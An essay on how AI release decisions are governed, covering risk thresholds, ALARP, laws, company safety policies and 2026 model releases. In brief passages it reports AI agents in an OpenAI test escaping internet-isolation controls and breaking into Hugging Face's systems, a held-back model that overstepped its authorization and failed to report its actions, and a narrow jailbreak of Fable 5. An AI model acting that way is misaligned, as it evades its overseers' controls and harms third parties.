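The acceptable risk depends heavily on the method used to set it. If an attack would kill 100,000 people, the loss at $13 million per death is $1.3 trillion, so a release worth $860 million breaks even if it raises the chance of the attack by about one in 1,500. Scaling the British criterion for 50 deaths in proportion gives a limit of one in 10 million a year, and the Dutch rule gives one in 10 trillion a year. The break-even figure covers the whole release rather than a single year, but that difference is small compared with the gaps between these limits.

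A regulator might also set the limit well below the break-even point as a margin of safety. A hundredfold margin would lower the limit from one in 1,500 to one in 150,000. Koessler and colleagues suggest a larger margin when the harm is more severe or harder to reverse.

### ALARP, and when benefits count

A single limit gives companies no reason to reduce risk further once they meet it. Many regulators therefore use two. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, whatever it would cost to reduce, and a risk below the lower one needs no further action. Companies must make any risk between the two "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until the next step would cost grossly more than it is worth. The ALARP principle goes back to a British law of 1974.

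Suppose a model's risk lies between the two limits, and a filter would prevent two expected deaths a year, a benefit worth $26 million. The filter would cost $100 million a year, mostly because it would also block honest biologists, so it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if "grossly" means ten times, ALARP requires the developer to add the filter unless it costs more than $260 million a year. The developer could leave out a filter that cost the same $100 million but prevented only one expected death every five years.

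ALARP keeps companies under pressure to improve, since a safeguard that is too expensive today may become compulsory when its price falls. Critics object that the principle is vague, makes companies too cautious and discourages innovation. The vagueness is a particular problem for AI if the developer alone decides which costs are "grossly disproportionate".

The filter's main drawback in this example was that biologists lost some benefits, so benefits still count between the two limits. Above the upper limit, the usual guidance is to ignore benefits. Koessler and colleagues think this guidance applies only to using the limit. In their view, whoever sets the limit should always consider benefits and allow a higher limit for a more useful activity. Once the limit is set, a company can't exceed it by arguing that its product is especially valuable.

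Drug regulators weigh the benefits of each drug separately, which suits products whose benefits vary widely. A limit for AI that ignored benefits might block a model that could help end an epidemic. But a developer with a finished model can nearly always describe some great benefit, and unlike a drug company, it does not have to prove that benefit in a trial.

A regulator could combine the two approaches by setting several limits in advance, such as a higher one for models that only vetted medical researchers can use and a lower one for models open to everyone. The size of the benefit would then affect the limit, but the developer could not renegotiate it just before a launch.

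### From a risk threshold to a test a developer can run

Koessler and colleagues recommend that AI companies use risk thresholds mainly to set their capability thresholds. A company would first set a risk threshold, then use a risk model to work out which of the AI model's capabilities would push the risk above it and which safeguards would bring the risk back down.

Suppose that, under the threshold, no release may raise the yearly chance of an attack that kills more than 1,000 people by more than one in 100,000. If ten groups a year would attempt such an attack, the model may raise each group's chance of success by at most one in a million. Researchers would then estimate what score on a test of laboratory knowledge corresponds to that increase, and that score would become the capability threshold. If safeguards stopped nine of the ten groups, the model could raise the remaining group's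 chance by up to one in 100,000.

This gives developers something they can test and ties it to a stated amount of harm. It also lets them treat different dangers consistently. Without a common measure, a company might withhold a model that adds one expected death through cyberattacks but release one that adds 50 through biological weapons.

Koessler and colleagues nevertheless want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them until risk estimates become more reliable. The number of groups in the example could easily be three or thirty, which would change the permitted increase tenfold. A strict rule would also tempt companies to choose assumptions that kept the estimate just under the limit. They want decision-makers to consider the estimate alongside expert judgement, capability tests and the model's benefits.

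The drawback of a threshold that only informs a company's decision is that the company can overrule it, which setting the threshold in advance was meant to prevent. As a partial answer, Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing the threshold could require the company to notify its board or a regulator with the power to veto the release. The people who want to launch the model would then no longer decide alone, though the uncertain risk estimate would still not determine the decision.

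Later work has not solved the problem with the estimates. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises developers to aim for thresholds that are "good, not perfect", because evidence about new abilities is so limited. Other researchers favour red lines, which rule out an ability whatever the safeguards. In 2024, for example, a group of Western and Chinese scientists proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. A red line avoids the need to estimate probabilities, but it also applies however large the benefits might be.

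### A survey of experts

For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts how far they agreed with 98 statements about such limits. They invited 379 people from the OECD's network of AI experts and from AI research, and 166 took part in September and October 2024. The scale ran from −2 ("strongly disagree") to 2 ("strongly agree"). The table paraphrases some of the statements.

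| Statement | Average answer |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |
| Governments alone should set them | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies should set them together | −0.03 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people should set them | 1.08 |
| Expert opinion should be a basis for risk thresholds | 0.63 |
| Limits in other industries should be a basis | 0.61 |
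| Cost-benefit analysis should be a basis | 0.59 |
| The risks people accept in everyday life should be a basis | −0.02 |
| Between an upper and a lower limit, companies should follow ALARP | 0.90 |

The experts rejected the idea of companies controlling the limit more firmly than anything else in the survey. They were much less sure how to choose a limit. They gave moderate support to basing it on limits in other industries, but also tended to agree (0.82) that such limits may not apply to AI. Their average response was exactly zero on whether crossing a risk threshold should automatically block a release.

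Respondents from the private sector were less willing to tie capability thresholds to a level of risk, with an average score of −0.08 compared with 0.70 for everyone else. A company might oppose the link because it distrusts risk estimates, or because it would then have to reveal how much risk it accepts.

The survey's respondents were invited and chose whether to answer. The survey also had no question about whether thresholds were a good idea, which may have made support for them look stronger than it was. None of the 98 statements specified a level of risk, so even if the answers had been unanimous, a developer could not have learned from them whether a one-in-a-million risk is too high.

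Schuett and colleagues also ran a public consultation, in which 45 people answered open questions on an OECD website. Thirteen of them discussed thresholds based on the probability and severity of harm, and one objected that nobody could agree on how to determine the probability. People who seek out such a website are likely to know and care more about AI than most, so their comments are weak evidence of what the general public would accept.

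A better survey could use the threshold method from patient research to find out what risk of a catastrophe people would accept for a release with a given benefit. The answers would be rough, because these risks might be thousands of times smaller than the ones patients struggle to picture. But the answers would still show whether people want a limit closer to the break-even figure of one in 1,500 or to the Dutch figure of one in 10 trillion.

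### Public authorities or developers

Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators should ideally set the limit, because much of the harm would fall on people outside the company. A developer's own limit is therefore likely to be too high, even if its managers are honest. A regulator's limit can also apply to every developer in a country, so a careful company does not lose customers to a careless one.

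The first argument against having a regulator set the limit is that developers know more about what their models can do and how people use them. A regulator may need years to hire people who can check developers' risk estimates, and checking may require the regulator to produce its own estimate for each model. If nobody can verify that companies meet the limit, it would mainly burden those that report their risks truthfully.

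Regulators have distorted incentives too. Newspapers will report the victims of a model that an agency approved, but hardly anyone can identify the patients who died because the agency blocked a useful one. Voters may also push regulators to be too strict. *Risk within Reason* warns that people at risk are likely to demand too much safety when they do not share the cost of providing it. Someone who never uses AI loses little directly from a very strict limit, while a patient waiting for a new drug may lose a great deal. Governments may also be too lax, for example by tolerating a dangerous model to stay ahead of a rival state.

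Developers should help estimate the risk, but their expertise gives them no special authority over the limit, because estimating a risk and deciding whether to accept it are different tasks. An engineer may know better than anyone how likely a dam is to fail, but that does not entitle her to decide how much danger the people in the valley should live with. Developers also lack some of the relevant facts, since intelligence agencies know more about who might attempt an attack.

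Regulators' distorted incentives are a better reason for caution, and a reason to have the limit set by a body that must also count the harm of refusing a release. The panels the experts preferred could include both patients waiting for treatments and people who would bear the risk without using AI. But a panel can be slow, and companies could dominate it if they supplied most of the technical advice. The surveyed experts agreed strongly (1.54) that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set.

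A national authority solves only part of the problem. American nuclear regulators consider the people within 50 miles of a plant when they limit societal risk, but an epidemic that began with an AI model could spread anywhere. The surveyed experts wanted the same thresholds across countries (1.14). Until governments agree on a common threshold, a limit set in Washington will also determine how much danger people in Nairobi face, although they cannot vote for the officials who set it.

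## Checking the decision against laws and company policies

None of the main American or European laws sets a maximum probability of catastrophe for an AI release. Some require the developer to judge the remaining risk acceptable, and others require it to publish its own rules and follow them. Company policies are more detailed, but they mostly set limits on what a model can do, not on how much harm it may cause.

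| Law, guidance or policy | Status in December 2026 | Limit on risk | Unit | Can benefits offset harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 (high-risk systems) | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Remaining risk must be "acceptable" | None | Not addressed |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | In force | None; developers must "assess and mitigate" | None | Not addressed |
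| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Voluntary, in use | Set by each developer | Measurable levels of capability | Not addressed |
| California SB 53 | In force | None | Severity only: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | Not addressed |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Applies from January 2027 | None | Severity, much as in California | Not addressed |
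| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | Left to each organisation | None | Yes |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Voluntary | No fixed limit | Capabilities, described in words | Yes, explicitly |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Voluntary | Safeguards or a halt at set capability levels | Capabilities; severe harm in deaths and dollars | No explicit rule |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Voluntary | Safeguards at set capability levels | Capabilities | No explicit rule |
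| Meta, July 2025 | Voluntary | No release above a set level | Help towards described attacks | Considered, without a rule |

Suppose a developer estimates that its model would raise the yearly chance of an attack that kills 200 people by one in 1,000. In California, it would have to publish a summary of its assessment, but could release the model if its own framework allowed that. If it had signed the European Code, it could release the model only if the risk met acceptance criteria it had chosen itself. OpenAI's policy would not class 200 deaths as severe harm, because its threshold is thousands of deaths.

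### Europe's "acceptable" risk

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The developer must reduce risks as far as "technically feasible", and the remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", though the Act does not define "acceptable".

Read literally, "technically feasible" in Article 9 is stricter than the British ALARP principle, which lets a company leave out a safeguard whose cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. In the earlier example, ALARP allowed a developer to omit a $100 million filter that would prevent one expected death every five years. The filter was technically feasible, so Article 9 might require it. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the EU had postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 9, to December 2027 or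 August 2028, depending on the system.

A frontier model usually falls under the EU AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose AI, which have applied since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires the developer to "assess and mitigate" such risks but does not specify how far the developer must reduce them. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine one that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide revenue.

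The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission, explains how developers can meet these duties. For each systemic risk, the developer defines measurable levels of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. The developer also explains how it will use these levels to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and why that approach is safe. It then assesses the model, leaves a margin for error, and "will only proceed" if it finds the risk acceptable.

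The Code leaves the most important choice, how much risk is acceptable, to the developer. A company could set its risk levels so high that no model would reach them for years. The main protection against this is that companies must justify their levels, and the Commission's AI Office can challenge a weak justification. Companies had given little justification in 2025. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, compared five companies' policies with the Code and found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had explained how it chose its thresholds. Anthropic had a more specific list of worrying biological and chemical capabilities, but shared it only with selected organisations.

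Signing the Code is voluntary. Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* calls this the easiest way to meet the legal duties and reports that OpenAI and most of its major rivals have signed. Meta declined, so it has to show another way that it complies with the Act.

### American laws that enforce a company's own promises

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. Only certain causes count, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce these risks, including those from models they use only internally.

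The 50-death threshold determines which risks a company must discuss but doesn't limit how likely such an event may be. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. The law treats a developer as large if its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million, so a large developer's fine for one violation would be less than 0.2% of its yearly revenue.

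The fine also gives companies a reason to promise less. Prosecutors can much more easily show that a developer broke a promise to withhold any model that gets past its safety filter more than once in 1,000 attempts than a promise to use "appropriate" safeguards. SB 53 makes it harder for a company to quietly abandon a strict policy, but does not require it to adopt one.

Disclosure can still change what companies pay attention to. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers it tracked under its main safety policy, because it did not fit a policy aimed at severe harms. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate framework, written to meet its duties in California and Europe, that includes harmful manipulation. Future of Being Human attributes the renewed attention to regulators, since there was little sign that the danger had suddenly grown. OpenAI describes its work on manipulation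 as exploratory, so that work may not yet have reduced the risk much.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". American courts often decide whether a risk was reasonable by comparing the likelihood and severity of the harm with the burden of avoiding it. Under that test, a developer might have been able to argue that withholding the model would have deprived patients of large benefits. But the developer would have had to guess what a court would later consider reasonable.

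Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. The amended version drops the ban and largely follows California's approach, but it requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours rather than California's 15 days. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

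The federal government has no equivalent law. The AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary guidance for any organisation that uses AI. It recommends documenting a system's benefits and risks, but it "does not prescribe risk tolerance". It also recommends stopping development and deployment where "catastrophic risks are present", until the organisation can manage them. Taken literally, that would stop every release with any chance of catastrophe, but the framework doesn't specify how likely a catastrophe must be for the risk to count as present. Several leading companies have also signed an agreement with President Trump to police their own models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

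### What companies count as catastrophic

Company policies set very different thresholds for the harms they cover. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's 2025 policy sets the threshold at 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems, and handles the lower legal thresholds in separate documents. An attack that killed 500 people would therefore be a catastrophe under California law and xAI's policy, but not under OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

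OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. A model at the High level needs safeguards against misuse, theft and the model's misbehaviour. At the Critical level, OpenAI promises to halt further development until its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI defines most of the levels in words, but one of the levels for AI that improves itself includes a number. A model reaches that level if OpenAI can make a full generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months.

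Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels", at which models may pose a "heightened risk of severe harm". It names the security level each one needs, but does not define severe harm. It describes its levels for AI systems that might work against their developers as exploratory, and sets no criteria for accepting the risk from those systems.

Meta's policy of July 2025 starts from outcomes Meta wants to prevent, such as an automated attack that takes over a well-protected corporate network. Meta releases only models that give no significant help towards these outcomes, and stops developing a model if it can "uniquely enable" one of them. A model that only matches a rival's dangerous abilities might not uniquely enable anything, so this rule could become easier to meet as other companies take more risks.

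xAI's policy has the clearest numbers, but they are poor measures of risk. Its model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. If each rewording of a question had an independent one-in-20 chance of getting an answer, someone who tried 20 versions would succeed 64% of the time. In practice the attempts would not be independent, and a question that fails once may keep failing. But a limit on single answers doesn't show how much a determined person could learn, or how many people would die as a result.

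### Anthropic's promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised, with exceptions, not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed temporary measures if the company could not put the required safeguards in place immediately. It also allowed Anthropic to consider weaker safeguards if a rival had already developed the same dangerous capability without equivalent protection.

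In February 2026, Version 3 replaced the promise with one that depends much more on competitors. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that a careful developer that stopped alone might make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The last row below is based on what the policy omits.

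| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Every rival with such a model has strong safeguards | To match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
| A rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
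| A rival with such a model has weak safeguards | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

A model is "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic may already have reached this threshold. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written article on a Swedish news site, reports second-hand that the company's stock-market filing changed from "may imminently meet" to "has met" its threshold for greatly accelerated AI development. Even if the report is correct, Anthropic has to delay only if it also has a clear lead or all its relevant rivals have strong safeguards.

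Anthropic's argument is sound for one company considered alone, but every company could use it to justify proceeding. In the earlier example of two developers, each added little risk if the other released its model anyway, yet together they more than doubled the chance of an attack. If both followed the new policy and neither had strong safeguards, the policy would not require either to stop.

The policy partly protects against this. Anthropic must admit when its models pose a high absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. When the comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the decision needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission. These approvals make it harder for managers to use competition as an excuse, but both bodies are still part of the company's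 own structure.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports a "rather negative" first reaction to the change, but notes that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in use. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that people had relied on the old promises, and that breaking them makes future agreements between companies harder. This objection matters especially because the policy now depends on rivals trusting one another's safeguards. He also gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to act on it.

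Amodei defends this strategy as a race in which one company's good practices spread to the others. If a responsible practice led new employees to choose Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take an interest in it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that such a race also pushes everyone to build more powerful AI, and that even the best current practice is "woefully inadequate".

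### A company's own weighing of benefit and risk

Version 3 also brought Anthropic's reasoning closer to that of drug regulators. Every three to six months, the company must publish a risk report that explains whether the risks of its models are "justified by corresponding benefits". It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model much more capable than any it has already analysed.

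The FDA also weighs benefits against risks without a formula, but it decides whether another organisation may sell its product. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision. An outside review is required only if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information readers would need to judge the risk, or if the Trust asks for one. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and can publish their disagreements, but they can't block a release.

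The policy does not explain how to weigh benefits against harms. Two reports could reach opposite conclusions about the same model if one counted every minute that users save as a benefit and the other counted only serious gains such as cures. Readers of a report can at least see the reasoning and challenge it, which is harder when a company states only that its safeguards are sufficient.

### How outsiders graded the policies

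In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI graded the safety policies of 12 companies. It used 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they assign responsibility for decisions. A policy scored 0% on a criterion if it did not mention it and 100% if it met the highest standard. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher gave the first score for each criterion, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

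Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind scored 20%, and the median was 18%. Anthropic's grade is for its May 2025 policy, so it does not reflect its 2026 changes.

The scores for defining a risk tolerance were among the worst. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%. Most companies described some outcomes they wanted to avoid, and Meta scored 75% on that criterion. But no company stated what probability of those outcomes it would accept or described a process for choosing its tolerance.

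A policy that matched the best score on every criterion would reach 54% overall, with 75% for assigning responsibility but only 39% for analysing risk. Companies could therefore improve their oversight quickly by copying one another, for example by appointing a senior risk officer. They could not do the same for setting a risk tolerance, because none of them had a good method.

The grades measure what companies wrote rather than what they did, so a careless company could outscore a careful one whose policy is short. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the safety information its policy had promised. SaferAI's researchers also helped develop the framework that the criteria come from, and SaferAI had helped G42, one of the 12 companies, write its policy. Other graders ranked some companies differently. AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do, gave Meta only 5%. The finding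 about tolerances is more reliable than the rankings, because anyone can check whether a policy contains a probability.

### Why developers prefer capability thresholds

Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the industry's reasons for using capability thresholds. Risk is hard to estimate because developers lack past catastrophes to learn from, a new model may fail in ways that nobody has seen, and the harm depends on how people and institutions respond, which is hard to model. Developers can measure a model's abilities much more easily.

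The Forum also considers thresholds based on computing power, which is even easier to measure. But a small model can be dangerous and a large one harmless, so the Forum recommends these thresholds only as a first filter. It accepts that capability thresholds don't account for how people will use a model, and that risk thresholds would be a more direct basis for decisions if risk could be estimated reliably.

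These are good reasons not to let an uncertain estimate decide a release automatically, but weaker reasons not to state a tolerance at all. A capability threshold already implies a tolerance, so a company could publish the rough probability and number of deaths it had in mind, and outsiders could then argue about whether the threshold fits. The Forum's other reason is that a risk threshold requires difficult public discussion of trade-offs. That is an argument for holding the discussion, since a capability threshold makes the same trade-offs but leaves them less visible.

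### Licensing before release

Some people want governments to require approval for frontier models before release, as the FDA does for drugs. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed an agency that could keep the most dangerous algorithms off the market until their developers had shown they were safe and effective. Sam Altman told a Senate committee in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable AI and be able to revoke the licence.

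Under a licensing system, a developer would submit its test results, risk estimates and safeguards, and could not release the model until the agency agreed. The agency might allow access only for vetted users, require monitoring, or withdraw the licence if new dangers appeared. The developer would have to show that the model was safe enough, so gaps in the evidence would count against release. Under SB 53, by contrast, a developer can release a model without anyone's permission.

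Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, opposes licensing. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he argues that general-purpose AI creates so many kinds of risk that a single agency could hardly understand them all. He also fears that the AI industry and its opponents would both put pressure on the agency, and thinks licensing would concentrate too much power over a basic technology. Instead, he wants the federal government to pay for specialised tests and require openness about the most serious risks, and private organisations to inspect companies to verify their safety claims.

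Ball's objection is strong against an agency that had to approve every use of a model, because no agency could weigh the benefits and harms of all those uses before each release. The FDA judges a drug for one stated use, but people use the same chatbot for tax returns, homework and questions about chest pain.

This argument is weaker against a licence that covers only a few extreme dangers. The agency could check whether a model would help someone build biological weapons or launch major cyberattacks, and whether people could lose control of it. It could leave medical advice and hiring to the regulators who already handle them. Ball's plan has government agencies test models for much the same dangers, so he seems to accept that they can acquire the expertise. The remaining disagreement is whether a bad test result should block the release or only inform the public and the government.

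Reviewing models quickly enough is a harder problem. The FDA usually aims to review a new drug in ten months, but a frontier model can fall behind its rivals in less than a year. In the earlier consumer example, each month of delay cost users $290 million, so a ten-month review would cost $2.9 billion. If the feared attack would kill 100,000 people, and each death is valued at $13 million, the review would be worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of the attack by at least about one in 450. A one-month review would need to lower it by only about one in 4,500. A licensing body would therefore need to review most models quickly and reserve long reviews for those that show signs of serious danger.

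Private inspectors could work faster than an agency, and several could compete to develop better tests. But if developers chose and paid them, inspectors would have a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. Ball's concern about political pressure applies in a different form to a public agency, because elected officials could push it to approve a favoured company's model or block an unpopular one. Fixed terms for the agency's leaders, published reasons for its decisions and a right of appeal would reduce that danger but not eliminate it.

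Amodei's proposals of November 2026 fall between licensing and inspection. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, he wants compulsory risk assessments, independent tests, and regulators who can stop the training or deployment of any model that fails safety requirements. If companies could release models unless a regulator stepped in, a slow agency would delay fewer useful models than under licensing, but a dangerous model could reach the public before anyone objected. The regulator could still order a company to switch off a model that runs on the company's own servers. But an order that came a day after a model's weights were published would be useless, so the case for requiring permission in advance is strongest for models released that way.

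## Choosing the form of release and the grounds for withdrawing it

A developer usually has options between giving a model to everyone and keeping it from everyone. The Frontier Model Forum lists several controls, such as checking who users are, giving them different levels of access, and releasing a model in stages. The forms of release below are ordered from the one that reaches the fewest people to the one that reaches the most, and the developer can undo less at each step.

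| Form of release | Who gains | Who bears the risk | What the developer can take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | The developer's staff, and others only through what the staff make with the model | Outsiders, if the model escapes its controls or someone steals it | All use of the model, unless a copy has got out |
| Vetted users | Selected organisations, and people who rely on what they repair or discover | Outsiders, if a vetted user leaks or misuses access | Each user's access |
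| General access, some functions refused | Anyone, except for the refused tasks | Outsiders, if someone gets round the refusals | Access or single functions, but not what users have already made |
| Full hosted access | Anyone, for any task | Outsiders, including people who never use AI | Access, but not what attackers have already learned |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with suitable computers, including people who want to alter the model | Outsiders, with no developer watching for misuse | Nothing |

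The benefit of each step toward wider release depends on the model. Releasing a model only to vetted users captures most of the benefit of using it to find software flaws, but does almost nothing for people who want help with letters and tax returns. A developer can also combine the forms by limiting the dangerous functions to vetted users and offering the rest to everyone.

A model kept inside the company can still endanger outsiders. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, AI agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI had never planned to release the model mainly responsible, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

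### Why nobody can recall published weights

People who use a hosted model send their requests to the developer's servers, so the developer can refuse a request, close an account, repair a filter or switch the model off. It can also review past use. Anthropic, for example, keeps customers' data from its model Claude Fable 5 for 30 days so that it can study attempts to get round the safeguards.

A developer that publishes the weights gives up all of this, because the model then runs on other people's computers. Those people can train it until it stops refusing dangerous requests, and share the altered copy. A safer version released later doesn't replace the old one, since anyone who prefers the dangerous version can keep it.

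Withdrawing a hosted model doesn't undo everything either. A criminal who used it to write an attack program still has the program. Competitors can also train their own models on its answers, which is called distillation, and keep those models after the original is withdrawn.

For honest users, the permanence of open weights is an advantage. A foreign hospital that built its record-keeping around a hosted American model could lose access overnight, as Fable 5's customers did in June 2026. If the hospital had downloaded the weights, it could keep using the model. This is a good argument for publishing models whose dangerous abilities are already easy to find elsewhere, because publishing them adds little risk. The argument is much weaker for a model with new dangerous abilities. A developer can host such a model first, learn how people misuse it, and publish the weights later if the danger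 turns out to be small. Waiting preserves that choice, whereas published weights cannot be recalled.

### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make it generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and had already found thousands of serious ones. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

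Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. It also committed up to $100 million in free use. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reported that the company later invited about 150 more organisations. Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's most capable models.

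Anthropic wanted safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs before a wider release. By June it thought it had them, and it offered one model in two forms, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). Fable 5 was open to the public but refused many requests about cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and went to selected organisations.

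To withdraw a model from some users but not others, a developer must be able to tell them apart. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to immediately cut off access to two of its models for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Customers could still use its older models.

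The government's letter gave no details of the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that someone had bypassed the safeguards by asking Fable 5 to read a program's code and fix the flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this had turned up a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Outside and internal testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden functions. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, developers could hardly release anything.

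If Anthropic's account is complete, Fable 5 added little risk and suspending it was a false refusal. But Anthropic was losing money every day the model was off, and officials may have had information they did not share.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter for requests of this kind. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that the filter also rejects harmless programming tasks more often. Ending the suspension this way therefore left Fable 5 less useful to honest programmers than it had been before.

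### Astra, and the version OpenAI held back

OpenAI faced a similar choice in August. On the 7th, it said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own safety policy. It slowed the model's development, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that it told the White House voluntarily. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, added that the company had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned training run.

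On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the rating means the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned a general release anyway, but limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. It warned that the safeguards might flag legitimate work as misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

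On 5 November OpenAI released the restricted functions as a separate model, GPT-6 Cyber, to selected customers who do authorised security work. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 serious unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and to develop working attacks on 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI gave all approved customers of the programme its previous, less capable cyber model straight away and planned to give them access to GPT-6 Cyber within weeks.

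Vetting users helps when the danger comes from what users want to do, but much less when the model does things nobody asked for, because an honest user can then cause harm by accident. OpenAI met this problem in late September, when it held back an updated version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done.

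Users of the most advanced model waited about seven weeks for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out on 17 November. Many of them lost little by waiting, because on 29 September OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Sol, which the list of releases in OpenAI's *Research* describes as having "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of the price. Outsiders would need results from the same test for both versions of Astra to judge whether the wait made it safer.

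### OpenAI's three stages

The day after it released GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes how a model moves from training to public release. According to 日本時事新聞, the process has three stages, and a model must pass a safety review before moving from one to the next.

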